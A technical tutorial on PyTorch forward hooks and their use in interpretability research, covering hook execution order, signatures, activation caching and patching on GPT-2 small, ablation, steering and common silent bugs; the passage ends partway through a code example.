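# PyTorch forward hooks: reading and changing a model's activations

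## How PyTorch runs a forward hook

PyTorch is an open-source Python library for building and running neural networks. A forward hook is a function that PyTorch calls each time a chosen part of a network has produced its output. The function receives that output and can store it, print it or return a replacement, which the rest of the network then uses. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, use hooks mainly to record a model's internal values and to swap those values between runs. Hooks suit this work because they don't require changes to the model's code, so users can add them to code that somebody else wrote. PyTorch's *Modules* (2026), the library's introductory note on the parts of a network, lists debugging and visualizing internal values among the uses of hooks.

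### Modules, activations and the residual stream

A PyTorch network consists of modules. Each module is an `nn.Module` object that holds one part of the network, usually with that part's learned weights, and its `forward` method computes the part's output from its input. Modules can contain other modules. In the example from PyTorch's note, a network called `BigNet` contains a linear layer `l1` and a smaller network `net`, which contains two linear layers, `l0` and `l1`. The modules form a tree, and each is named by its dotted path, such as `net.l0`. `named_modules()` lists all the modules with their paths, and `get_submodule("net.l0")` fetches a single module. People usually use these methods to find where to put a hook in an unfamiliar model.

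Forward hooks attach only to modules. Between its two layers, `net` applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, by calling the function `F.relu(x)`. No module corresponds to that step, so a hook can't be attached to its output, although the next layer receives the same value as its input. The network could also be written with `nn.ReLU()`, which is a module and can take a hook. The values a hook can reach directly therefore depend on how the model's author divided the computation into modules.

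An activation is a value that a network computes on the way from input to output, unlike a weight, which training has already fixed. A forward pass is one computation of the output from an input, and each pass produces new activations. In a language model, most activations are tensors (PyTorch's arrays of numbers) of shape (batch, position, width). The first index selects a prompt, the second a token in that prompt (a word or piece of a word), and the third an entry in the model's vector for that token. For example, running two ten-token prompts through OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which has a width of 768, gives activations of shape (2, 10, 768).

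GPT-2 is a transformer, a stack of blocks with the same layout. Each block contains an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their results to what was there before. If x is the activation that enters the block, the block computes

```
x = x + attention(norm1(x))
x = x + mlp(norm2(x))
```

where `norm1` and `norm2` rescale the vectors. The running sum x is the residual stream. After the last block the model converts it into logits, the scores it gives each possible next token before they become probabilities.

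A forward hook on the attention module receives only what attention adds to the stream, while a hook on the whole block receives the stream as it leaves the block. No module in this layout outputs the stream as it is just after attention's result is added. A function that runs before `norm2` can read it there, but replacing it changes only the MLP's input, because the second line still adds the MLP's result to the old `x`.

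### From `model(x)` to `forward`

Calling `model(x)` runs the model's `__call__` method. `nn.Module` supplies this method, which wraps the `forward` method that the user writes. According to *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, a post on the PyTorch developers' forum, this wrapper makes all module hooks possible because it lets PyTorch run other code before and after `forward`. Calling `model.forward(x)` directly performs the same arithmetic but skips that module's hooks without any warning.

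PyTorch runs hooks the same way at every level of the module tree. When the `forward` of `net` executes `self.l0(x)`, it calls the `__call__` method of `l0`, which runs any hooks on `l0`. The hooks on inner modules therefore run while the outer module's `forward` is still running, and a forward hook on the outer module runs after all of them.

The following simplified version of the `__call__` in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.module* omits keyword arguments, error handling and support for older features.

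```python
def __call__(self, *args):
    if no_hooks_here_and_no_global_hooks:
        return self.forward(*args)

    for hook in global_pre_hooks + own_pre_hooks:
        new = hook(self, args)
        if new is not None:
            args = new if isinstance(new, tuple) else (new,)

    args = capture(args)          # only if backward hooks exist
    output = self.forward(*args)

    for hook in global_forward_hooks + own_forward_hooks:
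        new = hook(self, args, output)
        if new is not None:
            output = new

    output = capture(output)      # only if backward hooks exist
    return output
```

The test at the top checks whether any hooks apply to the module. PyTorch keeps four tables of hooks on each module, for hooks that run before and after the forward and backward computations, and four more tables of global hooks that apply to every module. If all eight are empty, `__call__` skips the hook code and goes straight to `forward`. Adding a hook to one layer therefore doesn't stop the other layers from skipping that code.

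Otherwise the forward pre-hooks run first, the global ones before the module's own. A pre-hook receives the module's positional arguments as a tuple, even when there is only one. If it returns `None`, the arguments stay as they were. Any other return value replaces all the arguments, and PyTorch wraps it in a tuple if it is not one already. For example, if a module takes a tensor and a mask, a pre-hook that returns only a new tensor drops the mask.

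If the module has backward hooks, which deal with gradients, PyTorch next sets up the code that will capture the gradients at the input. Then it runs `forward`, followed by the forward hooks, again global before local. Return values follow the same rule as before. `None` keeps the current output, and any other value replaces it for the next hook and the rest of the network. A hook that only records something doesn't need a `return` statement, since a Python function without one returns `None`. Forward hooks also receive the input as the pre-hooks left it, because the loop above has overwritten `args`.

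PyTorch's last step is to set up the output so that backward hooks can receive its gradient. *PyTorch hooks Part 2* puts this step before the forward hooks, but in the source code it comes after them. If a forward hook changes the output, a backward hook therefore receives the gradient for the changed output rather than the one `forward` computed.

This source file dates from 2024. A newer copy on the DeepTab library's documentation site, *Source code for torch.nn.modules.module*, has the same order of steps and the same signatures for hooks on a single module. PyTorch's note on modules in the version 2.14 documentation also uses the same registration methods in the same way. PyTorch (2026) released that version on 2 September.

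### A worked example

Take a model with two parts. Module A doubles its input and module B adds 3.

```python
import torch
from torch import nn

class Double(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        return 2 * x

class AddThree(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        return x + 3

class Model(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.a = Double()
        self.b = AddThree()

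    def forward(self, x):
        return self.b(self.a(x))

model = Model()
x = torch.tensor(1.0)
model(x)                                        # 5

def return_ten(module, args, output):
    return torch.tensor(10.0)

def add_one(module, args):
    return args[0] + 1

handle = model.a.register_forward_hook(return_ten)
model(x)                                        # 13
handle.remove()

model.a.register_forward_pre_hook(add_one)
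model(x)                                        # 7

model.a.register_forward_hook(return_ten)
model(x)                                        # 13
```

With no hooks, A turns 1 into 2 and B turns 2 into 5. With only the forward hook on A, the hook returns 10, which replaces the 2, so B computes 13. With only the pre-hook, A receives 2 instead of 1 and produces 4, and B computes 7. In the last call, with both hooks on, the pre-hook changes the input to 2 and A computes 4, but the forward hook replaces the 4 with 10. B computes 13 again, so the final output doesn't show whether the pre-hook ran.

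A similar example from PyTorch uses a linear layer with random weights, and here the two hooks do interact. A pre-hook adds 1 to the input, and a forward hook adds the layer's input to its output. The first number of the output is −0.5059 with no hooks, −0.5752 with the pre-hook and −1.0980 with both. Adding the forward hook therefore changes this number by −0.5228, which is the first entry of the input after the pre-hook has added 1. This confirms that forward hooks receive the modified input. After the example removes both hooks, the first number returns to −0.5059.

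### Signatures and options

The two registration methods for a single module are

```python
module.register_forward_pre_hook(hook, *, prepend=False,
                                 with_kwargs=False)
module.register_forward_hook(hook, *, prepend=False,
                             with_kwargs=False, always_call=False)
```

and what the hook must accept depends on `with_kwargs`.

| Registration | Arguments the hook receives | What it may return |
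|---|---|---|
| Pre-hook | `module, args` | `None` or a new input |
| Pre-hook, `with_kwargs=True` | `module, args, kwargs` | `None` or a pair: new `args`, new `kwargs` |
| Forward hook | `module, args, output` | `None` or a new output |
| Forward hook, `with_kwargs=True` | `module, args, kwargs, output` | `None` or a new output |

By default, a hook receives a module's positional arguments but not its keyword arguments. If a model calls its attention module as `attention(hidden=x)`, a plain hook on that module gets an empty tuple for `args`, although `forward` still receives `x`. The `with_kwargs` option, which PyTorch added in the change *Allow Module forward-pre and forward hooks to take kwargs*, also passes the hook the keyword arguments as a dictionary. A pre-hook registered with this option must return the positional and keyword arguments as a pair if it changes either, and PyTorch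 raises an error if it returns anything other than `None` or a pair.

A forward hook receives exactly what `forward` returned, whether that is a tensor, a tuple or some other object. PyTorch does not wrap the output in a tuple as it does the input. It also does not check that a replacement output has the same form as the original, so a hook on a module that returns a tuple should normally return a tuple as well.

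Hooks on one module run in the order they were registered, but `prepend=True` puts a new hook ahead of the existing ones. In the example above, suppose A has the forward hook that returns 10 and no pre-hook, and a second forward hook adds 1 to the output it receives. Registered normally, the second hook turns 10 into 11 and the model gives 14. With `prepend=True`, it runs first and turns A's 2 into 3, which the other hook replaces with 10, so the model gives 13. Global hooks still run before a prepended one.

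The last option, `always_call`, exists only for forward hooks. It makes PyTorch run the hook even if the module raises an exception, which is useful for a hook that has to stop a timer or close a file. If `forward` itself fails, the hook receives `None` as the output. PyTorch still raises the original exception again after the hook runs, and it turns any further error inside the hook into a warning.

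### Handles and global hooks

Each registration method returns a handle whose `remove()` method removes the hook. PyTorch stores the hook in an ordered dictionary on the module, keyed by the handle's ID number, and `remove()` deletes that entry. Until then, the hook runs every time the module is called. Registering the same function twice creates two entries with two handles, so PyTorch runs the function twice per call.

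PyTorch also has a global version, `register_module_forward_hook`, which takes no module because it applies to all of them, including containers. The change that introduced it, PyTorch's *Add global hooks to `torch.nn.Module`*, was meant to spare users from registering the same hook on every module of a complex model. In the example above, a global hook runs three times per call, first for A, then for B and then for the whole model. It also runs for any other model in the same Python process. For that reason, PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, the reference page for version 2.13, limits its intended use to debugging and profiling.

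The global function has also changed since the 2024 source. It accepted only the `always_call` option then, and now accepts `with_kwargs` too. In the newer source that DeepTab carries, if a global hook uses both options and `forward` fails, PyTorch calls the hook without the keyword arguments. A hook written to accept them then raises its own error, which the user sees only as a warning.

### Backward hooks

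A gradient measures how much a final number, usually the training loss, would change if some earlier value changed slightly. PyTorch computes gradients in a backward pass, which runs from the output towards the input through a graph of the operations that the forward pass performed. A full backward hook, registered with `register_full_backward_hook`, is a function that PyTorch calls when it has computed the gradients at a module. The hook receives the module and the gradients with respect to the module's inputs and outputs. If it returns new input gradients, the rest of the backward pass uses them. In the demonstration in PyTorch's note, a hook on a linear layer returns 42 for every entry, and every entry of the input's gradient is then 42.

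To catch these gradients, PyTorch passes all the module's input tensors through one operation that returns them unchanged, and all its output tensors through another such operation. Each operation adds one node to the graph. According to *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, the backward pass reaches the output node first, where PyTorch saves the output gradients. At the input node, PyTorch has both sets of gradients and calls the user's function. If no input needs a gradient, as is common in a network's first layer, PyTorch calls the function at the output node instead. If no output needs one, PyTorch does not call it. The forward hook that returns a constant 10 prevents the function from running for module A, because the constant does not depend on anything for which PyTorch tracks gradients.

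The older kind, `register_backward_hook`, did not add the extra nodes. It attached the user's function to the graph node of the first output tensor that had one. That node represents only the last operation inside the module. If the module performs a single operation, the node's gradients are the module's gradients, and the forum post gives the convolution layer `Conv2d` as an example. In a module with several operations, the "input gradients" belong to some intermediate value, or to only part of the real input. PyTorch deprecated the method for this reason, and raises an error if a user registers both kinds on the same module.

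## Caching and patching activations with hooks

Caching uses forward hooks that save an activation and return `None`, while patching uses forward hooks that return a replacement activation. The examples here apply both to GPT-2 small from Hugging Face's open-source Transformers library, where the model's 12 blocks are the modules `transformer.h.0` to `transformer.h.11`.

### Caching every block's output

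An activation cache is a dictionary of activations from one forward pass. The function below registers a hook on each block, runs the model, and returns the logits and the cache.

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

repo = "openai-community/gpt2"
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(repo)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(repo)

def run_and_cache(inputs):
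    cache, handles = {}, []

    def save_as(name):
        def hook(module, args, output):
            h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
            cache[name] = h.detach().clone()
        return hook

    try:
        for i, block in enumerate(model.transformer.h):
            hook = save_as(f"transformer.h.{i}")
            handles.append(block.register_forward_hook(hook))
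        with torch.no_grad():
            logits = model(**inputs).logits
    finally:
        for handle in handles:
            handle.remove()
    return logits, cache
```

The hook checks for a tuple because blocks return a tuple in some versions of the library and a plain tensor in others. `detach()` detaches the saved tensor from the gradient graph, and `clone()` copies its numbers so that later code can't overwrite them. The outer function `save_as` gives each hook its own `name`. If the loop defined the hook directly, Python would look up `name` only when the hook ran, after the loop had finished, and all 12 blocks would save under the last name. The `finally` clause removes the hooks even if the model raises an exception.

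Caches of long prompts can get large. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page gives the model's longest input as 1,024 tokens. In 32-bit precision each number takes four bytes, so the block outputs for a full-length prompt take

```
12 blocks × 1,024 tokens × 768 numbers × 4 bytes ≈ 38 MB
```

Attention patterns take much more. Each attention module has 12 heads that work in parallel, and each head computes a pattern, which is a table of how strongly each position draws on each other position. All the patterns together take

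```
12 blocks × 12 heads × 1,024 × 1,024 × 4 bytes ≈ 604 MB
```

Halving the prompt length halves the memory for the hidden states and quarters the memory for the attention patterns. The two take equal memory at 64 tokens, and the patterns take less below that. An experiment that needs only the last position can save `h[:, -1].detach().clone()`, which cuts the hidden states from 38 MB to about 37 kB.

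### Patching one position in one block

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run and measures the effect on the output. The two runs use a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt, an altered version with a different answer. For example, the natural next word after "When John and Mary left, John gave milk to" is "Mary", but changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes it "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested GPT-2 small with the same kind of substitution on 500 prompts.

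```python
clean = tokenizer("When John and Mary left, John gave milk to",
                  return_tensors="pt")
corrupted = tokenizer("When John and Mary left, Mary gave milk to",
                      return_tensors="pt")
assert clean.input_ids.shape == corrupted.input_ids.shape

def run_with_edit(inputs, module, edit):
    def hook(module, args, output):
        if isinstance(output, tuple):
            return (edit(output[0]),) + output[1:]
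        return edit(output)

    handle = module.register_forward_hook(hook)
    try:
        with torch.no_grad():
            return model(**inputs).logits
    finally:
        handle.remove()

def patch_from(cache, layer, position):
    def edit(h):
        h = h.clone()
        h[:, position] = cache[f"transformer.h.{layer}"][:, position]
        return h
    return edit

clean_logits, clean_cache = run_and_cache(clean)
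corrupted_logits, corrupted_cache = run_and_cache(corrupted)
patched_logits = run_with_edit(corrupted, model.transformer.h[8],
                               patch_from(clean_cache, 8, 9))
```

The last call runs the corrupted prompt, but when block 8 finishes, the hook replaces the vector at position 9 (the final token, counting from 0) with the one from the clean run. Blocks 9 to 11 then process a residual stream that is clean at that position and corrupted elsewhere.

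The two prompts must line up token by token because the hook matches vectors by position number. Both prompts here have ten tokens and differ only at position 6. If the new name took two tokens, every later word would shift one position, and the hook would put the vector for "gave" at the position of the name's second token. The `assert` line catches a difference in length, but it doesn't catch prompts of equal length whose words fall at different positions.

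Researchers have handled token alignment in several ways. Zhang and Nanda compared replacing key words with similar ones of the same token length and adding random noise to the key tokens' vectors, which keeps the length fixed without a second prompt. The two methods gave different results for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, with noise producing a peak in the MLP layers two to five times as high as word replacement did. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur on real text, and they recommend replacing words instead. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score answers, accepts texts of different lengths and copies activations only at the positions that both texts have. This avoids a shape error but does not ensure that the tokens at those positions play the same role.

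### Measuring recovery

The usual measure is a logit difference, here the logit of " Mary" minus the logit of " John" at the last position. Recovery puts the patched run on a scale between the two unpatched ones:

```
recovery = (patched - corrupted) / (clean - corrupted)
```

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. Recovery is then (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75, so the patch closes three quarters of the gap. A score of 0 means the patch made no difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1. If the clean and corrupted runs give nearly the same logit difference, the denominator is close to zero and the score means little.

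A logit difference of 3 makes "Mary" about 20 times as probable as "John", since the ratio of the two probabilities is e³. Probability is a less even scale, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). The logit difference is also unaffected by anything that raises both logits equally. But it can rise because "John" became less likely, without "Mary" becoming more likely. A patch that simply damages the model can have this effect, as the corrupted run already favours "John". Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately as well.

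To find where the relevant information sits, researchers repeat the patch at every layer and position. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, does this with the same recovery formula. For the ten-token prompt the loop is

```python
mary = tokenizer.encode(" Mary")[0]
john = tokenizer.encode(" John")[0]

def logit_diff(logits):
    return (logits[0, -1, mary] - logits[0, -1, john]).item()

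top, base = logit_diff(clean_logits), logit_diff(corrupted_logits)
recovery = torch.zeros(12, 10)
for layer in range(12):
    for position in range(10):
        logits = run_with_edit(corrupted, model.transformer.h[layer],
                               patch_from(clean_cache, layer, position))
        recovery[layer, position] = (logit_diff(logits) - base) / (top - base)
```

This takes 12 × 10 = 120 patched runs, plus the clean and corrupted runs. Some of the results are known in advance, so any other value there indicates a bug. Each position in GPT-2 attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the clean and corrupted runs have the same activations at positions 0 to 5, before the prompts differ, and the 72 patches there must give 0. After the last block, nothing moves information between positions, so a patch there must give 1 at the final position and 0 everywhere else.

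Sweeps over smaller parts need more runs. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so patching each one at ten positions takes 1,440 runs. Attribution patching estimates the effects instead of running each patch. *Conversations* (2025), a paper on steering language models, describes multiplying the gradient of the logit difference with respect to each activation in the corrupted run by the clean activation minus the corrupted one. One backward pass gives the gradients for every place in the network, so the whole sweep takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate is a linear approximation of the model's response to each patch, so it can be wrong when a patch changes an activation a lot.

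### Which run to patch

The loop above patches clean activations into the corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the clean answer. Noising patches corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the clean answer depends on them. The call for noising is `run_with_edit(clean, ..., patch_from(corrupted_cache, ...))`.

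Patching in the two directions can identify different parts of the same model. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a part C that produces the answer from the outputs of two earlier parts, A and B.

| How C works | Clean into corrupted | Corrupted into clean |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | Only patching C restores the answer | Patching A, B or C breaks it |
| C needs either A or B | Patching A, B or C restores the answer | Only patching C breaks it |

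Their example of the first row is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel" but not "Peace", and the answer stays wrong. Restoring the neuron's output is enough, because the clean run had already computed it from both words. For the same reason, a high recovery score late in the network doesn't show that the answer was computed there.

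The case in the second row also occurs in real models. When researchers disable some attention heads, backup heads compensate for part of the lost effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups made up about 70% of it. Noising such a head would show only the remaining 30%, making the head look less important than it is.

Patching finds only what differs between the two prompts. With John and Mary swapped, it can locate the parts of the model that track who gave the milk, but not the parts that make the next word a name, because those do the same thing in both runs. Patching one part at a time can also miss parts that matter. When Zhang and Nanda patched each attention head of GPT-2 small separately and measured the logit difference, they detected only one of the three "name mover" heads, which earlier work had found to copy the answer to the output.

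### Ablation and steering

Ablation overwrites an activation with zeros or an average to see what depends on it. Steering adds a vector to an activation to push the model's behaviour in some direction. Both can use `run_with_edit` as it stands. Only the value that the hook returns is different:

```python
block = model.transformer.h[8]

# zero ablation
run_with_edit(clean, block.mlp, lambda h: torch.zeros_like(h))
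# mean ablation: mean holds 768 averages from a dataset
run_with_edit(clean, block.mlp, lambda h: mean.expand_as(h))
# steering: v is a vector of 768 numbers
run_with_edit(clean, block, lambda h: h + 5.0 * v)
```

TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, a guide to an interpretability library that uses PyTorch's hooks, has similar short recipes for ablation and patching.

The ablations here zero the MLP's output because this removes only the MLP's contribution to the residual stream. Zeroing a whole block's output would also erase everything earlier blocks had added.

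Heimersheim and Nanda slightly prefer mean ablation to zero ablation, since zero has no special meaning for most activations. In most cases, they recommend patching from a second prompt over either kind of ablation. The replacement is then a value the model actually produces, and the choice of prompt controls what changes. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while zeroing an activation could also affect how the model handles the language or the kind of sentence.

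### The first uses of patching

Later papers commonly trace activation patching in language models to two studies from 2020. In one of them, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%. To find which parts of the model contributed to this difference, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set individual neurons or attention heads to their values from the altered prompt. The neuron experiments used 17 sentence templates and 169 professions, each of which the tokenizer represents as a single token. On a separate set of sentences about pronouns, changing 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as large an effect as changing all of them.

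Geiger, Richardson and Potts called patching an "interchange intervention" in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020). They worked with BERT, a transformer, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They swapped the vector at one layer and one word between every pair of their 2,678 examples, making about 7 million swaps. They checked whether the model's answers changed as they would if it followed a simple procedure for handling negation. The answers matched the procedure on several subsets of the examples, the largest of which had 98 examples. Other papers use "causal tracing" either for patching in general or for the version with random noise, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the term.

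### Built-in capture in Hugging Face Transformers

Users of the Transformers library can read the most common activations without writing a hook. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, calling a model with `output_hidden_states=True` returns the embedding output and the output of each layer, or 13 tensors for GPT-2 small. `output_attentions=True` returns one tensor of attention patterns per layer. Some models normalize the last hidden state before returning it, so the final tensor may differ from what a hook on the last block would record. These options only read activations, so patching still needs a hook.

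Until February 2026, Transformers collected these values by rewriting the `forward` methods of the relevant modules at the start of each call and restoring them at the end. Cyrilvallez (2026), a member of the project, replaced this with forward hooks in pull request 43765, *Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation*, mainly for thread safety. Simple web servers often run one model from several threads at once, and under the old scheme each thread rewrote methods that the others were using. Threads could then collect the wrong outputs or hold on to memory indefinitely. In a test script with two threads generating text, memory kept growing with the old code but stayed stable with the new.

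The new version installs its hooks once, the first time a user asks for captured outputs. After that, the hooks do nothing unless a call requests capture. When one does, they append the outputs to a list held in a `ContextVar`, a Python variable that can have a different value in each thread. If another thread ran the model during a call to the hand-written `run_and_cache`, the hooks would save that thread's activations in the same cache. Capture in Transformers has the same problem when the user compiles the model with `torch.compile`. The compiler can't handle reading a `ContextVar`, so the library uses an ordinary global variable instead.

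Cyrilvallez timed 1,000 forward passes of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, on two sequences of 56 tokens each.

| | Rewritten methods | Forward hooks |
|---|---|---|
| Without capture | 33.7 ms | 33.3 ms |
| With attention patterns captured | 35.3 ms | 34.1 ms |

The extra time needed for capture fell from 1.6 to 0.8 milliseconds per pass. The benchmark script runs the passes without capture before the library installs any hooks, so their time of 33.3 ms doesn't include any time added by idle hooks. Cyrilvallez reported that idle hooks added too little time to see. The maintainers did not backport the change to version 4, so programs that use that version keep the old behaviour.

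## Common mistakes with hooks and how to test for them

Many mistakes with hooks don't raise an error. The model still returns logits of the right shape, and the experiment still produces a number. The examples below use GPT-2 small and the functions `run_and_cache`, `run_with_edit` and `patch_from` defined above.

### Hooks that never run

If a hook has no effect, the program may be calling `module.forward(x)` instead of `module(x)`. Calling `forward` directly skips the module's hooks, which is the reason an answer in the PyTorch forum thread *About the 'nn.Module.forward'* gives for calling the model itself.

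Calling `model.forward(x)` directly skips only the hooks on `model` itself. Hooks on the blocks still run, because the model's `forward` calls each block in the normal way. A test with a hook on a block can therefore pass even though a hook on the whole model doesn't run. If somebody else's code calls a module's `forward` directly, the user can often put a pre-hook on the next module, which receives the first module's output.

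Code can also use a module's weights without calling the module. PyTorch's attention module, `nn.MultiheadAttention`, passes the weights of its output layer, `out_proj`, to a function, so a hook on `out_proj` never runs. A hook on the attention module can read the values `out_proj` would have produced from the module's first output.

### Saved tensors that change or fill the memory

A forward hook receives the output tensor itself, not a copy. If later code edits the tensor in place, the saved value changes too. In this example, a ReLU that works in place follows the module that doubles its input:

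```python
net = nn.Sequential(Double(), nn.ReLU(inplace=True))
saved = {}

def hook(module, args, output):
    saved["shared"] = output.detach()
    saved["copied"] = output.detach().clone()

net[0].register_forward_hook(hook)
net(torch.tensor([-1.0, 1.0]))

saved["shared"]     # [0, 2]
saved["copied"]     # [-2, 2]
```

The first module produced [−2, 2], but only the copy still holds those values. `detach()` returns a new tensor that shares the original's memory, so later in-place edits change both. `.cpu()` copies a tensor that is on a GPU but returns the same tensor if it is already on the CPU, so code that saves correct values on a GPU server can save wrong ones on a laptop without a GPU.

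A patching hook that writes `output[:, 9] = new` also changes the tensor in any cache that stored it without cloning. `patch_from` avoids this by cloning `h` first. Editing a module's input in place is also risky. According to PyTorch's documentation, such an edit in a forward hook comes too late to affect that module's `forward`, but it can still affect the rest of the model. In GPT-2, the input to a block's first normalization is the residual stream, and the block later adds attention's result to that same tensor. A forward hook that edits this input in place does not change the normalized output, but it does change the residual stream.

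Forgetting `detach()` usually makes memory use grow with every batch. A tensor computed with gradients on holds a reference to the graph that produced it, and the graph holds the intermediate values needed for a backward pass. PyTorch can't free any of this while the cache exists. Running the model under `torch.no_grad()` prevents the problem because PyTorch then builds no graph. The *Model hooks* page of fastai, a deep learning library, describes a `Hook` class that detaches values by default and can also move them to the CPU. An experiment that needs gradients through the saved activation has to keep the graph, and should delete the cache after each backward pass.

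Saving slices can waste memory as well. `h[:, -1].detach()` is a view into the full tensor, so saving it keeps the whole tensor in memory, even though the slice has only one vector per prompt. Saving a clone of the slice instead lets PyTorch free the full tensor.

### Hooks left on after an error

If an exception occurs between registering a hook and calling `handle.remove()`, the hook stays on the model and changes every later run. The usual sign is a baseline that no longer matches its earlier value. This often happens in notebooks. Suppose a cell registers a hook that adds 5v to the residual stream, and then fails. Running the cell again registers a second copy, so the two hooks together add 10v. The variable `handle` now refers only to the second copy, so `handle.remove()` leaves the first one on the model.

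The `finally` clause in `run_with_edit` prevents this. A handle also works in a `with` statement, which removes the hook when the indented code ends, even after an error:

```python
with model.transformer.h[8].register_forward_hook(hook):
    logits = model(**clean).logits
```

The `always_call` option does not help, because it makes a hook run after an error but doesn't remove it.

To look for leftovers, users can count the entries in the hook tables before and after an experiment:

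```python
sum(len(m._forward_hooks) for m in model.modules())
```

The two counts should match, but they don't have to be zero, because libraries install their own hooks. Clearing the hook tables by hand can therefore break other features. For example, Transformers installs its capture hooks only once, so deleting them could stop `output_hidden_states` from working. If you lose a handle, reloading the model is safer.

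### Blocks that stopped returning tuples

Many blocks in Hugging Face Transformers used to return a tuple whose first item was the hidden state (the block's output activations), so hooks written for those versions use `output[0]`. The same blocks now return the hidden state directly as a tensor. On a tensor, `output[0]` still runs but selects the first prompt in the batch.

For a batch of 4 prompts with 10 tokens each and a width of 768, `output[0]` has shape (4, 10, 768) if the module returns a tuple and (10, 768) if it returns a plain tensor. The table shows the results of two in-place edits.

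| Edit | Block returns a tuple | Block returns a tensor |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0][:] = 0` | Zeroes all 30,720 numbers | Zeroes 7,680 numbers, all in the first prompt |
| `output[0][:, -1] = 0` | Zeroes the last token's vector in each prompt, 3,072 numbers | Zeroes the last entry of each vector in the first prompt, 10 numbers |

When a module returns a tensor rather than a tuple, `output[0]` is the first prompt in the batch. Steering with `output[0].add_(5.0 * v)` then changes only that prompt and raises no error. In a batch of four prompts, the average effect may look about a quarter as large as it should. A test with a single prompt can miss this mistake because the first prompt is the whole batch.

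A hook that saves `output[0]` can save the wrong activations if the module used to return a tuple and now returns a tensor. If later code takes `mean(0)` of the saved value, it used to average over prompts at each position, but now it averages over positions in the first prompt.

Other old hooks raise an error. For example, a hook that returns `(h,)` now passes a tuple to the next block, which expects a tensor. The same mismatch broke a Llama example in NVIDIA's Transformer Engine library, where the replacement for the Llama block still returned a tuple. *fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57* (sbhavani, 2026), which repaired the example, reports the error as `'tuple' object has no attribute 'contiguous'`.

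Sources differ on when the change happened. sbhavani dates it to version 4.57 for Llama, but lists only 4.57.3 as tested, so the change could be older. Paper Notes' *nnterp*, a summary of a paper about an interpretability library, puts it in version 4.54 and links it to many silent failures in existing code. Hugging Face's release notes, *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, make the earlier date more likely for Llama. In version 4.54, the developers cut the Llama files to about 500 lines and moved the handling of `output_hidden_states` out of `forward`. They did not list a new return type among the breaking changes, which may be why many users missed it.

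GPT-2's blocks have changed as well. They now output a plain tensor, while modules such as attention return a tuple, according to the description of the November 2026 release (0.8.4) of nnsight, a library for reading and editing activations. A hook that works on a block can therefore fail on the attention module inside it.

The fix is to check the type in every hook, as `run_and_cache` does, and to record the library version with the results. Code that must also run on very old versions should check for lists, because the attention code in Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2* collected its outputs in a list.

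### Position numbers during generation

When a language model generates text, it runs one forward pass for each new token. It normally stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens, the vectors later tokens need to attend to them, to avoid recomputing them. Each pass after the first then processes only the newest token, so Hugging Face's documentation gives the output a sequence length of 1 when the model uses stored keys and values.

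If the model generates five tokens from a ten-token prompt, a hook on a block runs five times. It first receives a tensor of shape (1, 10, 768), then four tensors of shape (1, 1, 768). A cache keyed only by module name keeps just the last tensor. An edit at position 9 works in the first pass and raises an index error in the second. An edit at position 0 raises no error, but it changes the activations of the first prompt token and then those of every generated token that passes through the model.

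For recording, the hook should append each tensor to a list. For editing, it can count the tokens it has already received:

```python
def edit_at(target, new):
    seen = 0
    def hook(module, args, output):
        nonlocal seen
        is_tuple = isinstance(output, tuple)
        h = output[0] if is_tuple else output
        start, seen = seen, seen + h.shape[1]
        if start <= target < seen:
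            h = h.clone()
            h[:, target - start] = new
            return (h,) + output[1:] if is_tuple else h
    return hook
```

Each call to `generate` needs a new hook so that the count starts from zero. The hook needs to edit the prompt's activations only once. If it changes block 8's output in the first pass, blocks 9 to 11 compute their keys and values from the changed stream, and the model reuses these for later tokens.

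Another option is to pass `use_cache=False`, which makes the model process the whole sequence in every pass. Positions stay fixed, so the hook needs no token counter, but it must make its edit in every pass. In this example the model processes 10 + 11 + 12 + 13 + 14 = 60 tokens instead of 14. nnsight has its own loop over generation steps, which lets users read each step separately.

Padding can also shift positions. Users normally pad the shorter prompts in a batch on the left before generation, so position 3 may be a word in one prompt and padding in another.

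### `hidden_states` that don't match a hook

Because the `hidden_states` list starts with the embeddings, the output of block 7 is at index 8. GPT-2 is also one of the models that normalize the last entry. With the cache from the clean run, the comparison is:

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    hs = model(**clean, output_hidden_states=True).hidden_states
    last = clean_cache["transformer.h.11"]

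    torch.allclose(hs[8], clean_cache["transformer.h.7"])   # True
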